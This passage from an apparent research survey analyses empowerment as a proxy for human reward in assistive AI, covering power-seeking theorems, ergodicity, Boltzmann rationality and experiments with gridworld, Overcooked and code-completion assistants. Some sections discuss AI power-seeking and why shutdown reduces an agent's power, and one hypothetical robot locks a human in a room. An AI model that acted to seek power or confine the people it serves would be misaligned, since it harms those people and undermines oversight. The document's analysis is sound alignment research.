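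The goal-blind part is the first term in each sum. When all goals are equally likely, it is 0.1 for both menus, and the menu with more empowerment is better. When the person is probably hungry, the meals are better on both parts. Adding the goal-blind part to empowerment would therefore correct only half of the error, because empowerment also overstates the value of being able to choose among wallpapers that hardly anyone wants. The assistant would still choose correctly if it gave the goal-blind part enough weight, but here one unit of reward would have to count for more than 5.3 bits. A complete correction would also weight the information by how much the outcomes matter.

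Either kind of correction requires an estimate of what people tend to want. This is less demanding than inferring one person's reward function from their behaviour, but it loses some of empowerment's appeal. It is also not obvious where a correction term would enter the existing proof, since the proof uses the uniform prior only to set the scale of the rewards.

### What survives when the prior changes

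Turner and colleagues' method of counting reassignments (permutations) of rewards also works without a uniform prior. For example, an agent may face a fork where going left leads to end state A, while going right leaves a choice between B and C. If the three end states have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments, and the best state lies to the right in four of them. The same reasoning applies to distributions over reward functions, so for any bounded distribution, going right has more power under at least half of its permutations.

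If the prior is symmetric, all its permutations are identical, so the majority result holds for the prior itself. Turner and colleagues point this out for independent and identically distributed rewards, and the uniform distribution over the simplex has the same symmetry. For other priors, the theorem doesn't establish whether our prior belongs to the majority. Suppose left leads to A, right leads to a choice between B and C, and the agent wants a single end state, which is A with probability 0.9 and B or C with probability 0.05 each. Right has more power under the permutations that move the 0.9 to B or C, at 0.95 against 0.05, but left has more power under the actual prior, at 0.9 against 0.1.

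Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting permutations treats them as equally important, although people may be more likely to specify some than others, and designers usually try to specify good ones. Turner has also argued that a prior favouring simple reward functions must give some probability to power-seeking ones, because swapping two states' rewards takes only a slightly longer program. The resulting lower bound on that probability can be very small. He later called this work's view of reward functions unrealistic, because they are used to train a system and need not be its goals.

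These results lend some support to the idea behind empowerment. When one state offers a copy of everything another offers and something more, it is at least as good for most permutations of any prior, and in deterministic cases like the fork it also has higher empowerment. But the theorems require this copying relation, so they don't apply to a choice between two reliable options and eight unreliable ones. They also cover only pairs of states. The permutations for which B is better than A need not be the ones for which C is better than B, so the pairwise results don't guarantee that one complete ranking holds for most permutations. Because the theorems concern optimal behaviour, they don't carry over to effective empowerment or show how much reward one bit of empowerment is worth.

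### Preparing for the worst goal

Someone who distrusts every prior can look at the worst case instead of the average. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) does this for skill learning, in which an agent learns a set of policies before it knows its reward. Popular methods choose skills z to maximize I(s; z), the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. This objective is classical empowerment with whole policies as the input and the state after a random number of steps as the output.

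The theorem concerns an agent that begins with some distribution ρ over states, learns its reward function r, and moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its total cost has two parts. Regret is the reward it loses by not being optimal, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ* from ρ is a charge for changing its behaviour. The agent picks ρ* to minimize

regret(ρ*, r) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ).

An adversary picks r to make this minimum as large as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with the best starting distribution, the largest total the adversary can force equals the maximum of I(s; z). They also prove that this starting distribution is the average of the learned skills' state distributions. An agent can produce this average by picking a skill at random and following it.

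When an agent must choose between two permanent rooms and γ is near 1, it does best to start with an equal probability of going to each. If the adversary then puts a reward of 1 in the left room, the agent should raise its probability of going there to 0.73. Its regret is then 0.27 and the penalty for changing its behaviour is 0.11, for a total of 0.38. If the reward is 5, the probability rises to 0.993, the regret falls to 0.03 and the penalty rises to 0.65. As the reward grows, the total approaches the capacity, ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and nearly all of it comes from the penalty.

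So the guarantee depends on how the agent adapts. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the assumed procedure is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent, a learning rule that measures step size by the change in the state distribution. They call the procedure idealized because it ignores how the agent collects data and updates its policy parameters. The setting is also limited to discrete MDPs with state-dependent rewards, although including the last action in the state can cover other rewards. The adversary can make rewards arbitrarily large, which is why regret contributes almost nothing to the worst case.

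The result also doesn't mean that high empowerment protects an agent against an unfavourable goal. Three rooms have a higher capacity than two, but their worst-case total is also higher, at ln 3 = 1.10, because a more empowered agent has more distant behaviours to prepare for. The theorem supports using the skills as a starting point within one environment, but it gives no reason to prefer environments or states with higher empowerment.

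Eysenbach and colleagues also find that the learned skills do not include every optimal policy, no matter how many skills the agent learns. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a polytope, and the policy at each corner is optimal for some reward function. Maximizing mutual information puts probability only on the corners furthest from the average, so it can leave out other corners.

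Three noisy options show how this happens. Each ends permanently in one of three states, with these probabilities:

| Option | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The maximum, 0.667 bits, is reached by using options 1 and 2 equally often. Option 3 lies only 0.467 bits from their average, so it gets no probability. But option 3 is the only good choice for an agent that wants C, which it reaches 30% of the time. An agent restricted to the learned skills would reach C 5% of the time. The worst-case theorem still holds because it lets the agent move to any achievable distribution after it learns the reward. The problem arises when a designer uses the learned skills as a fixed menu, as is common in hierarchical reinforcement learning.

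### When the goal is known

An optimal planner with a single, permanent goal gains nothing from options it will not use. Researchers who combine empowerment with a known goal therefore need another reason to value empowerment, such as that the goal may change or that the agent is still learning.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, ask how much empowerment an agent can keep while it pursues a goal. They compute classical empowerment over only those distributions of action sequences whose average value reaches a chosen minimum:

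maximize I(Aʰ; S at time t + h | s), subject to E[Q(s, Aʰ)] ≥ Q̄(s).

Here h is the number of steps and Q(s, Aʰ) is the expected return of taking those steps and then acting optimally. In practice, they set a trade-off parameter μ instead of the minimum. They modify the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to favour action sequences with high value as well as those with distinctive outcomes. At μ = 0 the result is classical empowerment, and a large μ gives the optimal policy.

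In a nine-by-nine grid with some walls, each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. At μ = 0, two-step empowerment averages 1.93 bits and regret averages 1.78, so keeping all of that empowerment is equivalent to adding a little less than two steps to the path. As μ rises, both fall to zero. The regret is small, but the calculation assumes that the agent acts optimally after two steps. An agent that kept maximizing empowerment might never reach the goal, and its total reward would then fall without limit.

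Catenacci Volpi and Polani also derive a policy from the measure and test it where the shortest route to the goal runs through a narrow tunnel with few options inside. At μ = 0.03 the agent stops at the entrance, and at 0.04 it stops one cell further in. It passes through and reaches the goal only at a higher value, 0.17 in their example. They interpret the stopping as caution in case a different goal appears.

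One experiment tested whether such caution helps by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps and comparing the return from then on. Over 10,000 simulations, an agent that had taken an empowered detour around a tunnel did no worse than one that had followed the optimal route to the original goal, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak evidence that the detour is worthwhile. The comparison leaves out the reward lost before the change and uses a single map. It also draws the new goal uniformly, the assumption that most favours keeping options open.

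The measure also penalizes noise. In another grid, an agent can reach one goal through cells where it often slips, or a different goal through a cell with a penalty of 1.5 instead of the usual 1. At μ = 10.2 it takes the noisy route, as an optimal agent would, but at μ = 6.7 it accepts the larger penalty to keep control. In both cases it delays committing to either goal for as long as it can.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani could not make the policy fully consistent with its own measure. When they recalculated the policy and the action values from each other in turn, the results oscillated, so they settled for a single pass. A different formulation avoids this difficulty. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, have the agent maximize a discounted sum of

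α R(s, a) + λ log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)].

The weights α and λ set the balance (the paper writes β for λ, but here β is the rationality coefficient). The probability p(a | s′, s) describes how well the action can be guessed once the next state is known. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which is one-step effective empowerment. For bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, the paper proves that each state has a unique optimal value and that repeated updates converge to it. Each update uses a procedure similar to Blahut–Arimoto, because the best policy depends on p and p depends on the policy.

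Suppose an agent chooses once between two reliable doors, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Each action leads to its own state, so the information equals the entropy of the choice, and the agent follows the familiar Boltzmann-rational rule with β = α/λ. With α = λ = 1, it picks the better door 73% of the time, giving up 0.27 in expected reward for 0.58 nats of empowerment. A person who seems to make mistakes could therefore equally be someone who values variety. Unlike a plain entropy bonus, however, the objective does not reward pressing useless buttons at random.

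Leibfried and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent first learns the empowerment of each state and then receives it as a bonus on top of the reward. This bonus favours states with many options, while the combined objective favours actions with distinct effects. They tested algorithms based on these ideas on MuJoCo, a simulator for robotics tasks, against standard methods that do not learn a model of the environment. Their algorithms performed better early in training and were competitive at the end, which fits their hypothesis that empowerment helps most while the agent's policy is still poor.

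The same objective could also suit an observer with partial knowledge of the goal. If R is the average reward under the observer's prior, the formula combines a preference for states that are good on average with a preference for control. But the proof of unique values holds for any positive weights, so the observer would still have to decide how much reward one bit of empowerment is worth.

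## Ergodicity and Boltzmann rationality in real environments and agents

A researcher chooses the distribution over goals, but the theorem's other two assumptions, ergodicity of the world and Boltzmann rationality of the person acting in it, are factual claims, so we can ask how often they are true.

### Which kind of ergodicity the proof needs

The condition stated in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is easy to meet because it requires only that some policies can reach every state from the start, even if there is no way back.

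*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard textbook definition, under which an MDP is ergodic if every deterministic policy produces a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states that the agent ends up in and never stops revisiting. Baumann and colleagues call this condition quite restrictive. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) requires even more, namely that the agent keeps reaching every state under every policy. Even the nine-cell grid and the two rooms with free movement fail the textbook condition, because an agent that always stays never leaves where it started.

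The proof needs something in between. With a finite β, a Boltzmann-rational human gives every action nonzero probability. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a lemma showing that if suitable policies lead from any state to any other, an agent that picks its actions at random also keeps reaching every state, because it sometimes makes each of the moves those policies would make. The same argument covers the Boltzmann-rational human, so it is enough that the human could get from any state to any other while the robot's policy stays fixed. Fixed cycles are not a problem, because the random distance to the future state averages over them.

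| World | Every state reachable from the start (printed) | Every state reachable from every other (needed) | One recurrent class under every policy (textbook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, free movement | yes | yes | no |
| Nine-cell grid | yes | yes | no |
| Nine-cell grid with a pit | yes | no | no |
| Hallway with two locking rooms | yes | no | no |
| The same hallway with random restarts | yes | yes | yes |

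The robot's policy has to stay fixed because the printed condition requires only that some robot would leave every state reachable. A robot that permanently locks a door satisfies the condition if a different robot would have left the door open.

With random restarts, the condition stated in the paper implies the one its proof needs, because an agent that can always be sent back to the start can reach from any state whatever it can reach from the start. Many games and benchmarks restart in this way. But restarts help only if the measurement extends past them. If a researcher samples future states only from the current episode, states that the agent can reach only through a restart will count as unreachable.

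Being able to return also makes little difference if returning takes longer than the horizon. Suppose a person tosses a coin to choose one of two rooms, and at each later step someone moves them to the other room with probability 0.001. The first choice doesn't matter in the long run, but it carries 0.93 bits of information about the future room at γ = 0.9, 0.59 bits at 0.99, 0.08 at 0.999 and 0.002 at 0.9999. The coin toss contains no information about the person's goal, so Lemma B.1 holds here only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, which Myers and colleagues used in training, this world behaves almost exactly like the locked rooms that refute the theorem.

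### Worlds with no way back

Outside games, changes are often irreversible. An agent cannot undo its own death, burn the same fuel twice or recover a deleted file that has no backup. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states that most physical systems are not ergodic, since they would break before an agent had explored them properly. The paper calls a system ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under a suitable policy, so these systems fail even the intermediate condition.

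Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, while one that always takes the safe route can continue indefinitely. With discounting, the better route depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99 the direct route is worth about twice as much as the safe one, and at γ = 0.9999 the safe route is worth about five times as much.

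This kind of risk affects empowerment mainly through the later terms of the discounted sum, which are all zero once the robot is gone. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its route, the choice carries only 0.005 bits of information about whether it survives the trip. An estimate with a short horizon will therefore mostly miss the risk.

Baumann and colleagues also describe environments that are not ergodic even though nothing breaks. For example, a robot might spend its whole working life in either a small town or a big city, so an average over the two would not describe either one. When several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing. This happens when a person and an assistant adapt to each other, but the proof avoids it by fixing the robot's policy. Baumann and colleagues list measuring how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are as an open problem, so it is hard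 to say how far a given test environment is from satisfying the ergodicity assumption.

Safe exploration methods handle irreversibility by keeping the agent in states it can return from. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) defines an operator that keeps only the states that the agent can both reach and return from. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent starts from a set of states known to be safe and explores outward, without a list of the dangerous ones. An assistant could use these methods to make its environment ergodic by construction, but it would then also have to prevent irreversible steps that the person wants to take, such as cooking an egg or signing a contract. Finding the best policy among all the guaranteed safe ones is also NP-hard, as the 2012 paper shows, so its method searches only a subset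 of them.

### Why connected worlds give every state the same power

The ergodicity assumption conflicts with the idea that some states are better to be in than others. Suppose an agent needs D steps on average to get from state s to state s′. It can go to s′ first and behave optimally from there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most D steps' worth of reward by doing so. If we multiply optimal values by 1 − γ, the value of s′ therefore exceeds that of s by at most (1 − γ)D. In the nine-cell grid, where D is at most 4, the difference cannot exceed 0.04 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this difference disappears for every reward function, and therefore for every average over reward functions.

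Wei and colleagues prove a similar bound for a slightly broader class of MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent leaves for good under every policy. In this class, the best long-run reward per step is the same from every starting state. Turner and colleagues' measure of power is also the same from every state when γ = 1 and the agent can reach any state from any other. At γ = 1, the measure depends only on the long-run patterns of behaviour that the agent can settle into, and such an agent has the same patterns available from every state.

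A building has a small wing of two rooms and a large wing of eight. From a wing's entrance, the agent can step into any room in that wing, stay for any length of time and come out again. Each room's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the rest of the building gives no reward. The wings are unconnected in one version, while in the other a corridor connects them and reaching a room in the opposite wing takes 20 extra steps. The table gives the average optimal value at each entrance.

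| γ | Separate: small wing | Separate: large wing | Corridor: small wing | Corridor: large wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.799 | 0.892 |
| 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.906 |
| limit at 1 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent discounts future reward too heavily for the corridor to matter. At γ = 0.999, the two wings are almost equally good, and the difference disappears as γ approaches 1.

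Differences in power at a long horizon therefore come from irreversibility. Prison, bankruptcy and shutdown reduce an agent's long-run prospects because they are hard or impossible to undo, and the proof excludes worlds with such traps. The theorem applies only in the limit where no state has more power than any other, so it cannot support the advice to move an agent towards states with high empowerment. That advice may still be good at moderate horizons, or in worlds where some changes are irreversible, but it needs a different argument.

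The theorem can still be useful for comparing assistants, because both sides of its inequality depend on the robot's policy, and in a connected world that policy can change the long-run reward from every starting state at once. In the earlier example, the human moves between two rooms and picks the rewarding one nine times out of ten. Suppose a robot overrides half of these moves, chosen at random, and puts the human in the left room. If the human keeps choosing as before, the average reward drops from 0.9 to 0.7, whichever room they start in. The mutual information between the goal and the far-future room drops from 0.531 to 0.172 bits. In this case, empowerment and reward are both higher with a robot that does not intervene.

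An even worse robot would lock the human in the left room permanently. The average reward would then be 0.5 and empowerment would be zero, so comparing the robots by empowerment would give the right result. But locking the human in makes the environment non-ergodic, so the theorem doesn't cover this comparison, even though permanent confinement is the worst thing an assistant can do to someone's options.

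### The case for Boltzmann rationality

The usual argument for the Boltzmann formula is that it maximizes entropy, given only that a person's expected value is within ε of the best possible. If one option is worth 1 and another 0, a margin of ε = 0.1 means the person chooses the better one 90% of the time, so β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A margin of 0.01 gives β ≈ 4.6. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* notes that the formula is widespread in psychology, economics and AI.

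This argument is about what a cautious observer should assume, and it is not evidence that people choose this way. If the observer also knows that a person tends to repeat mistakes, that adds a constraint and changes the maximum-entropy distribution.

The formula also makes the relative odds of two options depend only on their own values, which fits human choice poorly. If two equally good roads lead to work, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If a researcher lists the first road's ten lanes as separate options, the model gives that road 10/11, or 91%, though the listing presumably doesn't change which road commuters take. The predictions thus depend on how the researcher describes the actions, much as a uniform prior depends on how the researcher divides the world into states.

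### How well the model predicts people

The model also makes a claim that is easier to test, which is that once the current state and the goal are known, a person's past actions don't help predict the next one. Mistakes are therefore independent of each other. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people are consistent. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. The Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day.

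Laidlaw and Dragan propose that people choose a whole policy by the Boltzmann rule, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected return). An observer updates this distribution after each action they see. The distribution also needs a starting weight for each policy, before rewards are taken into account, and a parameter α sets how consistent people are assumed to be. If the three routes were equally good, α = 0.2, the setting used in most of their experiments, would raise the predicted probability of A from 33% to 91% after four days. Setting α = 1, which assumes less consistency, would raise it to 71%.

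Laidlaw and Dragan tested the models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each recording covers about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. The models predicted a player's next action from the play so far, in three kitchen layouts. Neither the Boltzmann-rational model nor a policy trained to play optimally was more accurate than random guessing in any layout. The new model, which used no human data before the game began, predicted almost as well as a model trained to imitate other human players.

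Boltzmann rationality does very badly in this result, partly because of timing. Most of the recorded actions are "stay", because people pause while the game runs on, and a model that gives high probability to steady work predicts every pause badly. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still worse than the other two. They had also set β to 10, the lowest value at which the simulated players still earned a reasonable score, instead of fitting it to the human players. A β fitted to the data could not have predicted the same data worse than random guessing, since β = 0 is random guessing.

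The same experiment supports the idea that people pursue rewards. A model that assumed players were consistent but did not use the game's reward seemed to predict well at first, because it had learned to predict pauses. Without the "stay" actions, it predicted poorly. This suggests that people roughly pursue the goal but repeat the same mistakes. The evidence comes from one game with a known reward, so it doesn't show how people behave when they make important choices slowly.

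A constant β is another simplification. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) replaces it with a function β(s), so that a person can be competent in one state and confused in another, and remarks that simple algorithms often overestimate human rationality in collaboration. Letting β vary only slightly weakens the link between empowerment and reward. The corrected inequality for a single choice limits the information an action carries about the goal to at most β times the gain over random choice, and it holds in each state with that state's β. An observer who knows only the largest β can use it in every state, but the guarantee is weaker.

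### When mistakes are systematic

Consistent mistakes do more harm. Suppose an office building has four rooms and an outdated directory that shifts every label by one. Each visitor wants one of the rooms, with all four equally likely, and follows the directory to the wrong one. The visitor's choice gives 2 bits of information about the room they end up in, the maximum for four rooms, but the average reward is zero. Visitors who ignored the directory and chose at random would average 0.25.

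An assistant that maximized empowerment would have no reason to correct the directory, because the choice would still carry 2 bits with the right labels, even though the reward would rise from 0 to 1. A visitor with a wrong map has the same effect as the contrary person in the discussion of Lemma B.3 and is a more realistic example.

Small errors are less serious. Suppose a person makes a Boltzmann choice using estimates that differ from the true values by at most δ for each option. The corrected inequality then becomes

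gain over random choice ≥ (information about the goal) / β − 2δ.

One δ covers the options the person overrates, and the other covers the underrated options in the random comparison. For a person with β = 10 whose action carries 1 nat of information about the goal, the guarantee is 0.1 − 2δ, so errors of 5% of the reward range reduce it to zero.

Habits that differ between people also undermine Lemma B.1, even in an ergodic world. The lemma relies on the goal being the only link between a person's current action and the far future. Suppose half of all people go left nine times out of ten, and the other half go right nine times out of ten, whatever their goals. An observer who sees one action learns something about the person's habit, which predicts where they will be much later.

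With two rooms, the first action carries 0.320 bits of information about the far-future room, the same as for the goal-driven human who picks the rewarding room nine times out of ten. But that human gets an average reward of 0.9, while people with these habits get 0.5, the same as from tossing coins. An assistant that learned its model of empowerment from many people's behaviour, without knowing who was who, could not use this number to distinguish the two groups.

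Methods that infer rewards from behaviour have the same weakness. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if a model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it will also infer the wrong reward from their behaviour. So systematic mistakes don't by themselves favour goal inference over empowerment. But a system that inferred goals could model the mistaken belief about the directory and correct for it, whereas the formula for empowerment has no term for such a belief.

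### Agents built on language models

Song and colleagues assume Boltzmann rationality for agents built on language models. At first sight, this assumption fits these agents better than it fits people. A language model assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a temperature setting. This has the form of a Boltzmann choice with β = 1/T.

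The resemblance proves little, because any distribution that gives every option some probability has this form if we define each option's value as the logarithm of its probability. The assumption is informative about the agent only if the scores rise with an independently defined reward. In a benchmark, a program that checks the result usually computes this reward. The agent works from a prompt and may never see that program. Every run uses the same model, so if the agent misreads the prompt once, it will probably do so again, which makes its mistakes systematic.

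Training gives a partial reason to expect a connection with reward. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model. The exact optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward / λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is a Boltzmann choice with the reference model's probabilities in place of uniform ones. If those probabilities did not depend on the goal, the corrected inequality would still apply, and the gain in reward over the reference model would be at least λ times the information about the goal.

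But the reference model also takes the prompt as input. Its responses already differ between tasks, whether or not they earn any reward, and the inequality doesn't cover this part of the information. An agent can therefore have high effective empowerment because it responds very differently to different requests, while the guarantee implies nothing about how well it serves them. Training also stops short of the exact optimum, and the training reward may differ from the benchmark reward.

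The assumption would be easier to test on these agents than on people. A researcher can put a language-model agent back into the same state hundreds of times, record how often it picks each action, and then force each action in turn to measure how often the task succeeds afterwards. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the task, the logarithm of each action's frequency should rise linearly with its success rate, with slope β. Frequent actions that rarely succeed would reveal systematic mistakes, which a measurement of empowerment alone would count as influence.

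## Training assistants to maximize human empowerment

Training an assistant to maximize a person's empowerment tests empowerment as a proxy for reward more directly than any bound does. The assistant doesn't try to infer what the person wants, so if the person's reward still rises, empowerment has worked as a substitute for the reward function. Researchers have run this test in gridworlds, video games and a code editor, mostly with simulated people.

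### Measuring the spread of random rollouts

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add an empowerment term to the assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human.

R_original covers whatever doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment. In the gridworld, heavy blocks trap a simulated person who heads straight for a goal but cannot move the blocks. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

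Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves. Each table entry gives the success rate over 100 trials and the mean number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
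| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, but the assistant learned nothing from this, so nothing changed until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. The empowerment assistant had no such failures, but a person starting from the centre needed almost twice as many steps with it as with goal inference given a short, correct list of goals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to goal inference, because a better model of the person might have used the waiting as a clue to where the goal was.

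Counting end states doesn't work when positions are continuous, so Du and colleagues instead use the variance of the final positions of a few random rollouts. This variance is fast to compute but differs from empowerment. Two end points ten metres apart have a larger variance than eight end points within one metre of each other, but a free choice between the two gives 1 bit of empowerment, while a free choice among the eight gives 3 bits. Random gusts of wind also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes equal noise everywhere.

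In a test of the empowerment bonus, 20 human players played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot could change the player's inputs. It saw the player's last 20 inputs but not the position of the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received the empowerment bonus. They rated the second copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more control over the craft with it, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

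This is good evidence that the bonus helps, but both copilots also received a reward during training for landing at the flags, so the study tested empowerment only as a supplement to task reward. The benefit also depended on the pilot. In simulations, a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed 8.5% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action did about equally well with either.

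### Estimating empowerment with two contrastive losses

Random rollouts require a simulator and don't reflect what people do. Myers and colleagues instead estimate effective empowerment from recorded play. The algorithm stores states and actions while the human and the assistant act together. It then draws examples, each with a state s, the human's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and a later state s⁺ from the same run.

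Three neural networks turn parts of each example into vectors. The first, φ(s, a_R, a_H), takes the state and both actions. The second, φ′(s, a_R), leaves out the human's action. The third, ψ(s⁺), takes only the later state. The inner product of either of the first two vectors with the third measures how well the later state fits what came before.

The first contrastive loss trains φ and ψ on a batch of N examples. Every φ in the batch paired with every ψ gives an N-by-N table of scores, in which the N true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training raises each true pair's score relative to the mismatched pairs in its row and column. Once training has converged, the score equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is after this state and these actions than it is in general. The second loss does the same for φ′ and ψ. Subtracting one score from the other cancels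 the general likelihood:

φ · ψ − φ′ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R)] + constant.

Apart from the constant, the average of this difference is the mutual information between the human's action and the future state, given the current state and the assistant's action.

In the slippery corridor, one move in ten goes the wrong way. Suppose the human tries left and right equally often and the later state is the next cell. After a move that works, the difference is log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits. After a slip, it is log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.531 bits, which matches the direct calculation. An assistant that dried the floor would raise the average to 1 bit.

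The algorithm gives the assistant this difference as its reward at each step. A standard reinforcement learning method then trains the assistant to maximize the discounted sum, and the cycle repeats with new play. Myers and colleagues say the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, which is true if all episodes have the same length. But if reaching the goal ends an episode, a positive constant rewards the assistant for taking longer.

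The assistant needed to plan ahead to do well. In the gridworld, an assistant that chose whichever action was most empowering at the moment did far worse than one trained with γ = 0.9. Leaving the assistant's own action out of both networks slowed learning, most of all in grids with many obstacles.

### Results in gridworlds and Overcooked

Myers and colleagues first used Du and colleagues' gridworld, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, both empowerment methods reached a similar reward, though the contrastive one learned more slowly. With more blocks, the contrastive method earned clearly more reward, while the rollout method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

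The second test was the cooking game Overcooked. A program from Laidlaw and Dragan's study, trained to imitate recorded players, took the human's role, and the assistant saw the kitchen as an image. The table gives the reward in each layout, with the error margins from the paper.

| Layout | Contrastive empowerment | Inferred reward | Rollout variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
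| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

The contrastive method beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. The rollout method almost stopped the cooking in the cramped room, probably because a badly placed assistant there blocks the only way through. So assistants with the same stated purpose can help or obstruct, depending on which estimator they use.

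The other baselines were weak. The assistant that inferred the human's reward did no better than random in two layouts and much worse in the third, so beating it doesn't show that empowerment is better than goal inference done well. The table also doesn't include an assistant trained on the true reward, so it is unclear how much of the possible reward the new method achieved.

In the coordination ring, the trained assistant waited for the human to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner, but following the human gave the human's choice more influence. This behaviour is desirable when the human has a reason for the choice.

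None of these experiments involved real people, which Myers and colleagues list as a limitation. The theorem linking empowerment to reward also assumes that the human adapts to the assistant, which a model imitating recorded players doesn't do. The results therefore support the training objective but don't test the theorem.

### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to a code-completion assistant. The assistant suggests a continuation, which the programmer accepts or rejects before typing more. The programmer's next token cannot carry more information about the later text than its own entropy, so typing text that a language model can easily predict gives the programmer little empowerment. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the assistant should write the predictable text and leave the rest to the programmer.

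Their method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and finds the longest stretch of the following text to which a language model assigns a total probability above 2^(−η). It then trains the assistant to write exactly that stretch and stop. If each token has a probability of 97%, the stretch is seven tokens long at η = 0.32 and 91 tokens long at η = 4. The method doesn't require ratings, test results or reinforcement learning.

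Predictability is only a rough guide to which choices matter. A variable's name is hard to predict and recurs throughout a program, so it carries a lot of information about the later text, but the program would run the same with any other name. An assistant trained in this way stops to let the user choose the name, just as it would for a real design decision. The example of the ten-position dial has the same problem.

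In the simulated tests, Google's Gemma 3 model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With each of three assistant models, Empower produced a higher rate of correct programs than every baseline, and with the smallest Llama model it more than doubled the best baseline's rate. The baselines included assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens, so choosing the stopping point by predictability seems to help. Gemma 3 had also written the training programs, so the assistant had practice predicting the same programmer it would help. However, Empower also beat the baseline when a larger Llama model played the programmer.

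A correct program can still take the programmer a lot of effort, so Ellis and colleagues also use a score that accounts for effort. An incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200. Empower also came first on this measure.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who each spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

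| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
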